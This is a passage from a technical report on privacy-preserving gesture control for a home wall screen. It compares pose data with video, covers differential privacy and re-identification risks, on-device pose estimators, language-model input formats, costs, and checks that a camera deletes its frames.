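A curious provider could probably also restore the original order without trying all of the roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ possible orders of a hand's 21 landmarks. Two neighbouring joints on a finger stay almost the same distance apart however the hand moves, so the provider could work out which landmarks are neighbours by finding the distances that barely change. Giving each device its own secret order would not help much, since the order could then identify the device. Shuffling may stop a casual observer from drawing the hand, but there is no reason to expect it to protect against an adaptive attacker.

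### What differential privacy would promise

All the results so far depend on which attackers the researchers happened to try. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attacker, including those nobody has thought of. Sivangi, Henderson and Deligianni (2025), in *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation*, give the standard definition. A randomised program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

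P[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much a single record can change the probability of any output, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Here δ is a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, and is unrelated to MIRAGE's correction.

For differential privacy to protect the person in front of the wall screen, each record would have to be that person's movement, and the program would have to add randomness before the upload. With an ε of 0.8 and a δ of zero, any given upload would be at most about 2.2 times as likely if one flatmate had made the gesture as if another had. If an attacker initially thought four flatmates were equally likely to have made it, the upload could make the attacker at most about 43% sure that it was any one of them.

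The privacy budget adds up with use, however. After five gestures, the total ε could reach 4, and the limit on the attacker's certainty would rise to 95%. The attacker may be less certain than that, but a resident who uses the screen every evening would soon have no meaningful guarantee of privacy.

A guarantee this broad would also hide the gesture, because any two movements, including a sweep and a raised palm, would have to produce similar uploads. With the same ε of 0.8 and two equally likely gestures, no recogniser could be right more than 69% of the time. A more useful guarantee would cover only the differences between people making the same gesture. To prove it, the developer would have to define precisely, in mathematical terms, which differences come from the person and which from the gesture.

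MetaGuard, an earlier anonymiser for virtual reality, avoids part of this problem by protecting only selected body measurements, such as height and wingspan. Its guarantee does apply to the person using the system. But when Nair and colleagues retrained their identification model on MetaGuard's output, it still identified 96.3% of 1,000 players from the information MetaGuard had left unchanged, compared with 96.5% without any protection.

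Even a very small amount of remaining detail can identify a person. In another experiment, the same type of model received only one number per frame, the rotation of the left hand. After training on more than three hours of data per player, it used 30 seconds of these numbers to identify the right player among 500 in 84.2% of recordings. A mathematically correct guarantee for a few chosen measurements can therefore still leave most people identifiable.

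The guarantee from Sivangi and colleagues protects different people, those pictured in the images used to train a pose estimator. The record in their definition is one training image. During training, they limit how much each image can influence the estimator, then add random noise to the updates. This makes it hard for someone who has the finished estimator to work out whether a particular photograph was in the training data, or to reconstruct it.

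To recover some of the lost accuracy, the method treats a version of each image as public and adds noise only to what the estimator learns from the full image. This weakens the privacy guarantee, which does not cover anything visible in the public version. With an ε of 0.8, the estimator placed 82.6% of keypoints close enough to their true positions to count as correct by a standard measure.

This kind of protection would matter if the wall screen's maker used customers' footage to improve its pose estimator. It doesn't protect a resident whose gestures the finished estimator processes, because the estimator would still output that person's wrist, elbow and shoulder positions as accurately as it could, and the screen would upload them. The maker could therefore accurately advertise "differentially private pose estimation" without protecting the people who use the screen.

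Carr and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for MIRAGE, and they did not test whether its output still reveals sex, age or health. They say developers should not tell the people recorded that MIRAGE anonymises their data. If outsiders can obtain or query MIRAGE, Carr and colleagues advise combining it with controls on who can use it, contracts that restrict how recipients use the data, or limits on how long recipients keep the data.

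## What recognition loses when pose replaces video

An anonymiser reduces recognition accuracy by moving the keypoints. Even without one, a wall screen that uploads only pose data discards most of the picture, including details that some gestures depend on. The experiments below used full-size pose estimators or laboratory motion capture, so their results don't include the extra errors from estimating pose on a small chip like the one in Han and Wu's camera.

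### Video and pose on the same gestures

In *How do Foundation Models Compare to Skeleton-Based Approaches for Gesture Recognition*, Käs, Burenko and colleagues (2025) tested pose and video input on the same clips. They filmed 13 people making 14 arm signals for warehouse robots, such as raising a hand for attention or crossing both arms to say stop, and added a class for all other movement. They trained a network, HD-GCN, on joint positions from a pose estimator. For video, they trained a classifier on the output of V-JEPA, a general-purpose video model. They also gave Gemini Flash 2.0, a hosted model, the video and written descriptions of the gestures, but no training examples.

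| Method | Input | Trained on these gestures | First guess right | Right answer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-GCN | Pose | Yes | 94.4% | 100% |
| V-JEPA | Video | Yes | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Video | No | 42.1% | 79.2% |

Using pose data instead of video did not worsen recognition here and may have improved it. But the researchers chose arm signals that do not depend on the fingers, which suits pose estimation.

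Gemini's score is even weaker than it looks, because a program that always answered "other" would have scored 44.3%. Nobody makes a signal in 782 of the 1,766 test clips. Gemini recognised every "follow me", for which people raise both hands, but missed 90.2% of the signals for left and 50.9% of those for right. A program with keypoints only has to check which wrist is up to tell left from right. Gemini Flash 2.0 is an early 2025 model, and newer ones may do much better. The video contained enough information to recognise the signals, since the V-JEPA classifier succeeded with the same footage after training.

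Everyday activities are harder to recognise from pose than deliberate signals. In results listed in *SUGAR* (2025), the pose network 2s-AGCN recognised 84.2% of actions in the Kinect collection of 40 people but 55.7% in Toyota Smarthome, which contains recordings of daily life at home. Neither test included people from the training data. Activities at home often involve objects, and furniture hides joints, but the effect of each cannot be worked out from these two figures.

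The review *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026) reports 85–95% "utility" for skeleton-based and similar methods. This range is rough because the papers it covers use at least six datasets and several measures of success. The review also reports a 60–80% improvement in privacy, but 20 of the papers tested only a naive attacker and three tested an adaptive one.

### What keypoints leave out

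Keypoints leave out whatever surrounds a joint. The wrist follows much the same path whether the hand holds a cup, a remote control or nothing. If a resident holds up an album cover and asks the screen to play it, the pose data shows only a raised arm.

Pointing is also harder to interpret without the image. In *Beyond Language* (2026), models find the object a person is pointing at using the whole image and a box marking the hand. Keypoints alone could give a line from the elbow through the fingertip, but they wouldn't show which object it reaches. A screen could work around this by storing the position of each lamp in advance.

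Pose data captures some contact. If the estimator tracks the hand, the distance between the tips of the thumb and forefinger shows a pinch fairly well. But a tap on the arm of a sofa looks like a hand stopping in mid-air, because pose data doesn't include the sofa.

Body keypoints also leave out facial expression. To infer hidden emotions, Guo and colleagues added 52 measures of expression and a face mesh, which has 1,434 numbers per frame compared with 75 for the body. A developer could upload such a mesh, but it would also record the shape of the resident's face. Guo and colleagues note that pose features still degrade when something blocks the view, the head turns or the hands occupy few pixels.

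*Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) tested how well multimodal models predict judges' scores for dives and figure-skating elements. The correlation between predicted and real scores was at most 0.28 with the original video and close to zero with skeletons drawn on a white background. The study used uncropped video because cropping might remove the height of a jump or the splash of a dive, and the skeletons also leave out the splash.

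### Backgrounds and new rooms

Leaving out the room can also help recognition. A video network learns from the whole frame, so if most of its training clips of a sweep came from rooms with a grey sofa, it may associate the sofa with the sweep. It would then make more mistakes in a flat with different furniture. This is called scene bias. A pose network cannot make that particular mistake because its input does not include the sofa.

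The argument is sound, but the gesture experiments here do not measure the size of the effect. Käs and colleagues filmed in 15 indoor and outdoor settings but reported one overall score for each method, so their results do not show how well the V-JEPA classifier would perform in an unfamiliar room. Cropping the picture to the person made little difference to Gemini, which scored 34.7% with whole frames and about 33% with cropped ones. This is unsurprising, since Gemini had not trained on those settings and so could not have learned misleading associations from them.

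A new room also tends to mean a new camera position, which can greatly reduce a pose network's accuracy. The pose network 2s-AGCN had an accuracy of 21.6% in one Toyota Smarthome test with an unfamiliar camera view and 53.3% in another. Even if the furniture no longer mattered, the wall screen's maker would need training clips from many heights and angles.

### Giving pose data to a language model

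A network like HD-GCN recognises only the gestures in its training data. A language model might interpret a gesture that nobody programmed, which is a good reason to use a hosted model. But these models learned mainly from text and pictures, so the format of the skeleton data matters. A developer can send the coordinates as numbers, draw them as a stick figure, convert them into learned tokens or describe the movement in words.

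Pose data is easiest to send as numbers. *GestLLM* (Kobzarev, Lykov and Tsetserukou, 2025) states that current models handle sets of coordinates poorly without extra training, but reports no test of this. The best evidence comes from a gait clinic, discussed below, where several models did badly with unprocessed movement data.

Drawing pose data as images lets a multimodal model use its vision. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) showed models only moving dots at a person's joints and asked them to pick the action from three options. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 34–41%, while guessing would score 33%. Two human viewers averaged 93%. However, each model received only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that would be about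 a quarter of a second, which is too short to show a whole sweep.

Unconnected dots are also an unusual kind of image. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Later versions recognised a body, but tilting the image by 20 degrees disrupted every model tested.

A pose drawing is clearer with lines between the joints. Monte e Freitas and colleagues directly compared original footage with drawn skeletons by giving one hosted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same exercise material in both forms. They averaged accuracy across the possible answers so that a common answer would not dominate the score.

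| Task | Guessing | Original footage | Drawn skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about still frames | 43.1% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Checking whether a person follows a guideline | 50.0% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| Spotting errors in weightlifting | 50.0% | 56.0% | 55.2% |

Using skeletons barely reduced performance, but on the two video tasks the models did poorly even with the original footage. They tended to call an exercise correct whatever the video showed. These tasks require judging the quality of a movement, and telling a sweep from a raised palm should be easier.

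Pose data can also be given to a language model as learned tokens, without being drawn. *Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which an encoder compresses the pose sequence and a small network, called a pose translator, converts the result into the internal form that the language model uses for words. Video is optional. The developer needs access to the language model's internals, which hosted services generally do not give, so this approach suits an open model on the developer's own server.

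### Describing movement in words

A written description works with any model that accepts text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Human Motion Understanding via Structured Motion Descriptions*, generate one by fixed rules, without a neural network:

1. The program calculates 26 joint angles in each frame, such as the bend of an elbow or the height to which a thigh rises.
2. It smooths each series of angles and splits it wherever the joint changes direction, ignoring changes of less than five degrees.
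3. It writes a phrase for each part, such as a left hip that "increases 3° → 81°" in the first 0.9 seconds.
4. It adds how far the whole body moved and turned.

The researchers compared these descriptions with learned tokens, using the same seven-billion-parameter language model and questions with ten possible answers. On one set of questions, the descriptions scored 66.7% and the tokens 50.1%. On a second set, the scores were 90.1% and 22.0%. The token encoder was trained on motion data similar to that in the first set and performed badly on data from another source. A wall screen that relied on learned tokens might therefore need a new encoder whenever its maker changed the pose estimator.

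Describing poses in words also has drawbacks. The language model still needed a small add-on, and training it for the questions took about seven hours on one server graphics card. A full description uses about 4,000 tokens, whereas ten seconds of video in Google's Live API uses 2,580. Describing only the three most active joints reduces the text to about 1,000 tokens. The 26 angles also include no joints beyond the elbow, so an open palm and a fist produce the same description.

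Joint angles leave out limb length, which removes one of the cues to identity in pose data. In the invented figures for the resident's sweep, the device could write that the right wrist rises above the shoulder and then moves across 8% of the picture in 0.3 seconds. Nobody could work out the proportions of the resident's arm from that sentence. But Zhang and colleagues' text also gives average pelvis height, which would reveal roughly how long a person's legs are, and the timing of the movement remains.

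For hands, developers use different rules. *GestureGPT* (2023) describes how far each finger bends, which fingers are close together or touching, where they point, which way the palm faces and where the hand is. GestLLM records whether each finger is in or out of the fist and which of eight directions it points in. Kobzarev and colleagues tested GestLLM on four hand signs, including the Vulcan salute from *Star Trek*, using about 200 images of each. At 0.7 metres, GestLLM averaged 93.2%, while GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, averaged 92.3%.

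GPT-4o's accuracy fell to between 20% and 50% beyond about two metres, while GestLLM's held up until the hand tracker failed at about four. That difference would matter in a living room, where a sofa could easily be three metres from the screen. But Kobzarev and colleagues cropped the images for GestLLM and gave GPT-4o the whole picture, which may explain part of the difference. Their paper also describes the input to GestLLM's language model in one place as an image plus text, so the test may not show how well the model recognises gestures from text alone. All four signs were static poses, so the test did not cover movements.

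Hand descriptions can also mislead a model by implying more certainty than the measurements support. The prompt in *Semantic Motion Anchors* (2026) states that finger data is coarse and instructs the language model not to invent finger movements unless the speaker's words strongly imply a gesture such as pointing or counting. The model would have no such words to rely on if someone gestured silently to the wall screen.

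### Familiar and unfamiliar gestures

The case for a language model rests on how well it interprets gestures it has not seen before. *Gestura* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with clips filmed from another person's viewpoint, which is close to a wall-mounted camera's view. The researchers withheld a tenth of the gesture types from training. GPT-4o scored each system's answer by how closely it matched the intended meaning.

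| System | Input | Familiar gestures | Unfamiliar gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GestureGPT | Words from hand landmarks | 72.1% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the gesture collection | Video | 73.5% | 66.8% |
| Gestura | Video and hand landmarks | 84.7% | 65.7% |

Working from pose described in words, GestureGPT did nearly as well as an ordinary video model on familiar gestures, but it trailed video by about 22 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. Pose may not fully explain that gap, because GestureGPT works without training examples, while the two video models had trained on similar clips. Six open video models without that training scored between 2.9% and 11.8%, so raw video alone does not make a model good at recognizing gestures.

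Li and colleagues also sent video from prototype glasses to their model on a server. Thirteen volunteers improvised gestures for eight commands, and the system's first guess was right in 37.5% of the 104 attempts. It recognised none of the 13 gestures for raising the temperature and two of the 13 for lowering it. The researchers found that the system had trouble telling upward from downward hand movements, much as Gemini confused left and right. Subtracting keypoint coordinates would give the direction, but it would not explain why a volunteer chose that gesture. The system took 7.8 seconds on average to answer, which is far too long for skipping a song.

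### A classroom and a gait clinic

Two complete systems show how much depends on preparing the data before a language model receives it. *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (Platt, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) describes one that analyses recordings of university lectures. The system blurs faces and estimates 25 keypoints and a gaze direction for each student. It then deletes the video and passes these estimates as text to QwQ-32B, an open language model, which writes a timeline of each student's behaviour and attention.

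The researchers show that the process runs from start to finish, but they give no accuracy figures for the timelines. They compared some of the model's output with the videos and judged that it captured changes in behaviour reasonably well. A study with about 15 human raters was still under way.

The researchers report that the model often called students distracted when they looked to the left, although they could have been looking at a second screen. The keypoints and gaze directions contained no information about the screen. The researchers suggest giving the model the positions of the board, screens and doors, the same remedy as storing the position of a lamp.

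The paper also says that the system takes about 12 frames from each minute of video at a rate of five frames a second, but that rate would produce 300. If 12 is correct, the system takes one frame every five seconds and could miss a hand that goes up briefly. The system is also not a test of the wall screen's design, because instructors upload the full recording and the language model runs on the same computer as the pose estimator. The video leaves the classroom, although no outside AI provider receives the data.

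*MotionDecipher* (Ma, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, though not from an ordinary camera. The study used joint angles and foot forces from 122 patients at a gait clinic, where infrared-style motion capture tracks reflective markers on the body. Its program first converts the measurements into trends, comparisons with healthy walkers, summary statistics and rhythms. It then keeps the features that clinicians usually report, finds a similar description written by an expert, and gives both to the language model Kimi-K2, which uses them to write a report.

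The researchers scored each report by how many of its findings matched the clinic's own. A match required the right body part, movement and moment in the stride. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MotionDecipher (with Kimi-K2) | 0.91 |
| Fixed rules, without a language model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3, given the measurements directly | 0.72 |
| GPT-5, given the measurements directly | 0.63 |
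| Kimi-K2, given the measurements directly | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Max, given the measurements directly | 0.60 |

The same language model scored 0.62 when given the measurements and 0.91 when given a prepared description and an example. Fixed rules alone scored slightly higher than the best model given the measurements directly. Ma and colleagues devised the scoring method themselves, but MotionDecipher also came first on five other metrics.

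If an earlier preparation step leaves something out, the language model cannot report it. In one case, MotionDecipher's report omitted a change in hip rotation that the clinicians had recorded. The study did not compare movement data with video, and a webcam's keypoints would be much less precise than the clinic's markers. Still, the study suggests that the wall screen's maker should send a hosted model a description of the movement instead of a list of coordinates.

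### Gesture scores that are too high

Many published gesture scores are weak evidence of how well a system would work for a new user. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) examines a 2021 paper that reported about 99% accuracy on ten gestures, using 18 keypoints per person from drone footage. The 2021 paper used data from six people, with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing.

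Varga argues that all the frames were probably pooled and split at random. Frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so a network could score well by matching a test frame to its neighbour in the training set. It could also learn how those six people are built and how they move. Keeping all of a person's recordings on one side of the split would prevent both problems. Varga infers the flaw from the paper's description and its suspiciously similar training and test curves, and six language models reached the same conclusion, but none of this shows how accurate the network would have been on new people.

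Some of the results above may also come from tests on people who appear in the training data. Käs and colleagues do not say whether the people in their test clips also appear in the training clips, although HD-GCN scored 93.0% on new people in a separate set of traffic-control gestures. Li and colleagues left whole gesture types out of training for one test, but for familiar gestures they split the collection by video, so the same person may appear in both the training and test data.

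If the four flatmates each recorded a few sweeps while setting up the wall screen, a test on familiar people would help the maker estimate how well the screen recognises their sweeps on later days. The visiting friend has recorded nothing, so only a test on new people would predict how often the screen misreads a guest.

### Which commands the wall screen could keep

The table applies these findings to the shared flat. It assumes a good pose estimator that runs many times a second and an upload without an anonymiser.

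| Command | Does pose data suffice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an arm to pause | Yes | The wrist is above the shoulder |
| Sweep a hand sideways to skip a song | Yes | The wrist positions show the direction |
| Cross both arms to stop | Yes | Both wrists cross the body |
| Give a thumbs-up to save a song | With hand landmarks, at close range | Body keypoints do not show how the fingers bend |
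| Point at a lamp to switch it on | Only if the screen knows where the lamp is | The lamp is not in the data |
| Tap the arm of the sofa to pause | Not reliably | The data does not show contact with furniture |
| Frown to skip a song | Only with facial landmarks | Body keypoints do not show expression |
| Hold up an album cover to play it | No | The cover is not in the data |
| Hold up a letter to add its date to the calendar | No | The text is not in the data |

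The two commands the screen already has, pausing and skipping, both survive, and neither needs a hosted model.

Pose data is less helpful for deciding whether a movement is a command. A resident who raises a palm to greet a visiting friend produces almost the same keypoints as one who wants to pause the music. The screen could be set to respond only when the resident's head faces the camera, which the positions of the nose and ears would show. But if the friend stood next to the screen, the greeting would still pause the music.

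## What pose extraction costs on the device

Most pose estimators used to get these recognition results need far more memory than a cheap camera has. To extract poses inside the camera, the wall screen's maker has to either use a smaller, less accurate estimator or pay for a better processor.

### A camera with one megabyte of memory

STICKFIGURE, Han and Wu's pose-only camera, runs on a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) with 1 MB of working memory and 2 MB of permanent storage. YOLO26n-Pose, a pose estimator considered lightweight on other hardware, has 2.9 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), which alone would exceed that storage. Han and Wu's estimator has 294,300 parameters.

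Working memory is harder to economise on. A neural network converts a picture into a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records where some visual pattern appears. If each value takes one byte, the stack occupies

height × width × channels

bytes. The early layers have the finest grids, so every extra channel there is expensive. The camera's image buffers and the rest of its software share the same megabyte, and Han and Wu therefore limited any single stack to 256 KiB, or 262,144 bytes.

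Their network uses few channels while the grid is fine and adds more after shrinking it. Halving the height and width leaves a quarter of the positions, so each one can have more channels. The table compares the largest stack in their design with two others, using the same formula.

| Stage of the network | Grid | Channels | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage, as built | 72 × 72 | 48 | 248,832 bytes |
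| Early stage, if widened as much as the last one | 72 × 72 | 80 | 414,720 bytes, over the limit |
| Last stage, as built | 9 × 9 | 320 | 25,920 bytes |

Shrinking a model this much reduces accuracy most at the elbows and wrists, which arm gestures depend on. Han and Wu added a small network that samples a finer grid around each estimated elbow to correct its position, then uses the corrected elbow to place the wrist. On the Kinect collection of 40 people, this raised wrist accuracy by about two percentage points and activity recognition by 1.3, without raising peak memory use.

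### Accuracy of the small estimator

Han and Wu compared STICKFIGURE with a larger estimator, RTMPose-S, paired with a program that finds the person first. They used 20 of the 60 actions in the Kinect collection, chosen because those actions depend mainly on pose. A joint counted as correctly placed if it was off by less than a tenth of the person's height or width in the picture, whichever was larger, which is roughly 15 cm for a standing adult.

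| | STICKFIGURE | RTMPose-S with a person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 294,300 | 8.34 million |
| Multiply-and-add operations per frame | 29.6 million | 4,447 million |
| Joints placed correctly | 78.40% | 85.60% |
| Activities recognised | 74.99% | 90.30% |
| Arm activities recognised | 63.10% | 83.90% |

The smaller estimator is about seven points less accurate at locating joints, which lowers activity recognition accuracy by 15 points, and by 21 points for arm activities such as waving, pointing and crossing the hands. Of the 20 activities, these are the most similar to the wall screen's commands. The screen has only a few gestures to tell apart, so it would probably make fewer mistakes than these figures suggest, but still more than with the larger estimator.

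The picture's resolution and cropping limit what the camera can detect. If the picture is 144 pixels across and covers three metres of living room, each pixel covers about 2 cm and a wrist is three pixels wide. The camera uses only the central square of a wider picture, which could cut off someone at the end of the sofa.

### Speed and power

The chip finishes the skeleton for 95% of frames within 0.107 seconds of receiving the picture, and it produces about 8.3 skeletons a second. A sweep lasting 0.4 seconds would appear in three or four skeletons, which is enough to show its direction. A hosted model might receive only one video frame, which would not be enough.

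Running continuously, the chip draws 611 milliwatts, or 14.7 watt-hours a day. That is negligible for a screen plugged into the wall, but it would drain a typical phone battery in about a day. The figure excludes the image sensor and the program that recognises activities, which runs elsewhere. The prototype sent its records over a wire, so a Wi-Fi radio would also add to the total.

To save power, the camera stops estimating poses after about five seconds without motion. It then compares frames once a second, which lowers the chip's current by about 63%, and restarts pose estimation when something changes. The first skeleton follows 121 milliseconds after the camera detects motion. However, if a resident who has been sitting still makes a 0.4-second sweep, the sweep would fall between two checks about 60% of the time, and the camera would miss the command unless the resident moved in some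 other way first. The maker could have the camera check more often, but this would save less power.

### New rooms and one home

A pose estimator that works well on a public dataset may be less accurate under different lighting or against a different background. Han and Wu tested theirs in three indoor settings, using a photograph of each empty room to adapt it. It placed 74.16%, 70.12% and 66.30% of joints correctly, compared with 78.40% on the Kinect dataset. They attribute the two lowest scores to cluttered backgrounds.

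Adapting the estimator with labelled pictures of its intended user raised those scores to between 80% and 84%. To get the best accuracy, residents would therefore have to give the maker pictures of themselves, the kind of data the camera is meant to keep private. The photograph of the empty room is a smaller concern. Somebody else may receive it, because the adaptation happens outside the camera, but shrinking it to 36 by 36 pixels did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

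Live activity recognition reached 72.22% and 73.89% in two sessions, both in the room where pose estimation worked best. Han and Wu did not test whether a recogniser trained in one session would work in another.

The researchers also installed the camera in one elderly person's home for three days. Nobody labelled those recordings, so they show how often the system's output changed but not how often it was right. To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled a separate session of about 40 minutes in which the system had to distinguish four states. STICKFIGURE scored 96.45% on a measure that combines wrong and missed detections, compared with 89.31% for XiNet Pose, another estimator for microcontrollers. But STICKFIGURE's output still switched to a wrong state 91 times, more than twice a minute. A wall screen with that fault would need to wait for several consistent skeletons before pausing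 the music.

The trial involved one person, and the design assumes that usually only one person is in view. In the shared flat, the visiting friend on the sofa would be a problem for recognition as well as for privacy. Han and Wu leave multi-person tracking to future work.

### Trackers on phones and in browsers

A phone removes most of these limits. *InstantHMR* (Adjel, Chalabi and Bonnet, 2026) describes a body tracker for the neural processing unit, the part of a phone's chip that speeds up AI models. On a Samsung Galaxy S23, the model takes 5.5 milliseconds per person. In a working app that also prepared the picture and refined the pose, a typical frame took 12.7 milliseconds, and the app ran at 30 frames a second for more than five minutes.

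The delay a user would notice was much longer, at 124 milliseconds from the camera sensor to the drawing on the screen. The phone's camera software took 94 of those milliseconds before the app received the picture, so a faster pose estimator would barely shorten the delay. Uploading one frame per second takes longer still, because a gesture waits half a second on average for the next frame, and the network and the hosted model then add more delay.

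With the camera on, the whole phone drew 4.47 watts, compared with 0.79 watts when idle. The battery fell from 23% to 20% in about five and a half minutes, so a full charge would last around three hours. When the app processed a stored video instead, the phone drew about 2 watts less. Adjel and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the camera, which a video upload would also need, but they did not measure the camera separately. With the stored video, the phone used about 55 millijoules per frame above idle. STICKFIGURE's chip uses about 74 millijoules per skeleton, so the phone draws more power mainly because it produces poses more than three times as often. The comparison is rough because Adjel and colleagues subtracted idle power and tested only one phone, with one camera run and one stored-video run.

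Cheaper hardware is much slower. Without the neural processing unit, the same model took 93 milliseconds on the S23 and 294 on a Galaxy A14, or about three poses a second. Adjel and colleagues did not test Apple's equivalent unit.

With the refinement step, the estimated joints were off by an average of 45.2 mm on one standard test, after correcting for position, size and rotation. But licences restrict many of the training images to research, and the version that a company may use in a product had an average error of 68.8 mm. The wall screen's maker therefore could not simply reproduce the 45.2 mm result.

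The tracker also outputs 45 numbers that describe the person's body shape and 68 that scale the bones. A developer who uploads the full output would send a detailed record of each resident's build, which gesture recognition does not need.

Hands need a separate tracker because a hand fills only a few pixels in a picture of the whole body. Google's tool uses one model to find the palm and another to place 21 landmarks on the hand. According to Google's *Hand landmarks detection guide*, finding the palm is the slow part, so in live use the software repeats it only when it loses the hand. In Qualcomm's *MediaPipe-Hand-Gesture-Recognition*, these models together take less than a millisecond on the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a phone chip, and about eight milliseconds on the slower QCS8275. These times don't include capturing or preparing the picture.

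The same tracker runs in web browsers, where Google's *Hand Landmarker* advises developers to process only the latest camera frame and skip any that arrive while the software is busy. This keeps the response current, but a slow laptop would record fewer points along a fast sweep of the hand.

Tests of complete systems better reflect the delay users experience. *Touchless Intraoperative Image Access System Based on Vision-Based Hand Tracking* (2026) describes an image viewer that surgeons control with their hands. It took 46 milliseconds to process each frame and ran at about 22 frames a second. *SurfaceXR* (2026) combines hand tracking from the wearer's viewpoint with a smartwatch's motion sensors. Researchers filmed the delay between the finger lifting and the result appearing on a laptop. The delay was 95–118 milliseconds for pinches and 224–238 for swipes. Swipes took longest because the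 software needs the finger's whole path to tell a swipe from other movements, and faster hardware would not remove that wait.

More accurate hand trackers need more powerful hardware. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026) reports that Google's tracker runs at 30 frames a second without a graphics processor. The more accurate WiLoR needs a graphics processor but copes better when something partly hides the hand. *EgoHand* (2026) reports that, on a server graphics card, WiLoR takes 27 milliseconds per frame and another tracker, which smooths the movement afterwards, takes 170.

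A device that only has to recognise fixed gestures may not need keypoints. *Scale-Gest* (2026) switches between small gesture detectors according to the battery level and processes only the part of the picture around the hand. On a laptop, this cut energy use from 6.9 to 1.6 millijoules per frame, with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds. Adjel and colleagues may have used a different method of measurement, so the figures do not show how much energy a developer would save by leaving out pose estimation.

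An anonymiser would use even more of the device's resources. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* calls for tests that report speed, memory and energy use on small devices, as well as privacy. It also warns that one differentially private method for video may be too slow for such devices.

### When the cloud is faster

Processing video on the device can be slower than sending it to the cloud. In a hypothetical example, a clinic films a patient walking for ten seconds in 4K, and a phone needs 80 seconds to analyse the video. Using a cloud server might take 95 seconds in total over a mobile connection, but only 65 seconds over fast Wi-Fi, which is 15 seconds faster than the phone.

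If the server takes the same time in both cases, the slower connection adds 30 seconds to the upload. The phone finishes first only when the upload takes over 15 seconds longer than on the fast Wi-Fi. With a good connection, the clinic would get its results sooner by uploading the patient's video, so it would need another reason, such as privacy, to keep the video on the phone.

If the clinic's clip ran at 30 frames a second, the phone in this example would spend about a quarter of a second on each frame, some 20 times as long as Adjel and colleagues' app on the S23. That is acceptable for a walking report but too slow for live gestures such as skipping a song. The wall screen also needs far less detail than 4K video provides.

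Some companies upload video for accuracy. *Evaluation of Smartphone Camera Positioning on Artificial Intelligence Pose Estimation Accuracy* describes an exercise platform that runs a light pose estimator on the phone and heavier, more precise ones in the cloud. With such a product, video may still leave the phone even though the phone can extract poses itself.

Some products may still upload video because they keep an old design. Srivastava (2026), in *The Server Doesn't Need to See You Move*, writes that most consumer products for analysing movement, including the author's own, send a full video file to a server. Srivastava argues that this made sense when phones could not estimate poses in real time and makes less sense now. Srivastava proposes sending only landmarks, but the savings are projected, and the author plans to test the new design against the existing product before presenting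 it as final.

### Data volume and charges

Each STICKFIGURE record is 76 bytes. At 8.3 records a second, the camera sends about 630 bytes a second, or 55 MB a day. Video at 2 megabits a second would total 21.6 GB a day, about 400 times as much.

The wall screen uploads still frames, which need less data than that. If each 768-by-768 JPEG is 100 kilobytes, a four-hour evening produces 1.4 GB of images, compared with 9 MB of pose data. An ordinary home connection can handle either amount, but the difference would matter on a mobile plan or for a company that stores data from thousands of homes.

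A smaller upload does not necessarily cost less to process, because providers commonly charge for hosted models by the token, and written numbers use many tokens. The table is based on 258 tokens per second of video, the rate for Google's Live API, and an assumed 96 tokens per pose (12 joints, two coordinates per joint and four tokens per coordinate). The price of one dollar per million tokens is hypothetical, chosen to make the costs easy to scale.

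| Input for one hour | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Video at one frame per second | 928,800 | $0.93 |
| Coordinates as text, 8.3 poses a second | About 2.9 million | $2.87 |
| Coordinates as text, one pose a second | 345,600 | $0.35 |
| Twenty gestures, each described in 50 tokens | 1,000 | $0.001 |

On these assumptions, sending every skeleton as text would cost about three times as much as sending the video. Sending one pose a second would be cheaper, but it would not show the direction of a quick sweep. These ratios would change if a provider charged different rates for text and video, and the model's replies would cost extra in every case.

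The large saving comes from uploading only a brief description of the movement, and only when someone makes a gesture. The device must therefore be able to tell a possible gesture from other movements, such as reaching for a drink. If it can also recognise a specific gesture, such as a sweep, it doesn't need a paid hosted model to do so.

*Frame-Synchronous Hand Gesture Detection by Projected Winding Order* (2026) notes that browser effects that send video to a generative model require a server and a charge for each use, and take seconds or minutes instead of a few frames. Those effects redraw the picture, which takes more computation than naming a gesture.

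### Checking that the camera deletes its frames

Extracting poses on the device protects the residents only if the firmware, the software built into the camera, discards each frame. Han and Wu's firmware does this by overwriting old frames with new ones in a few fixed areas of memory. A buyer would normally have to trust the maker's claim that frames are discarded, and a camera that secretly saved one every hour would respond to gestures in the same way.

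A resident can check how much data the camera sends, because many home routers show each device's data use. Encryption hides the content of an upload but not its size. A camera that should send 55 MB a day but sends several gigabytes is probably uploading video. The check would not reveal an occasional picture, because a 100-kilobyte image would add less than 0.2% to the day's total.

Han and Wu suggest that a future version could enforce the limit instead of only monitoring it, by blocking anything that is not a valid 76-byte record and capping the rate at about 5 kilobits a second. A single uncompressed 144-by-144-pixel frame is 41,472 bytes, more than 500 times the size of a record, so they conclude that raw frames could not get through.

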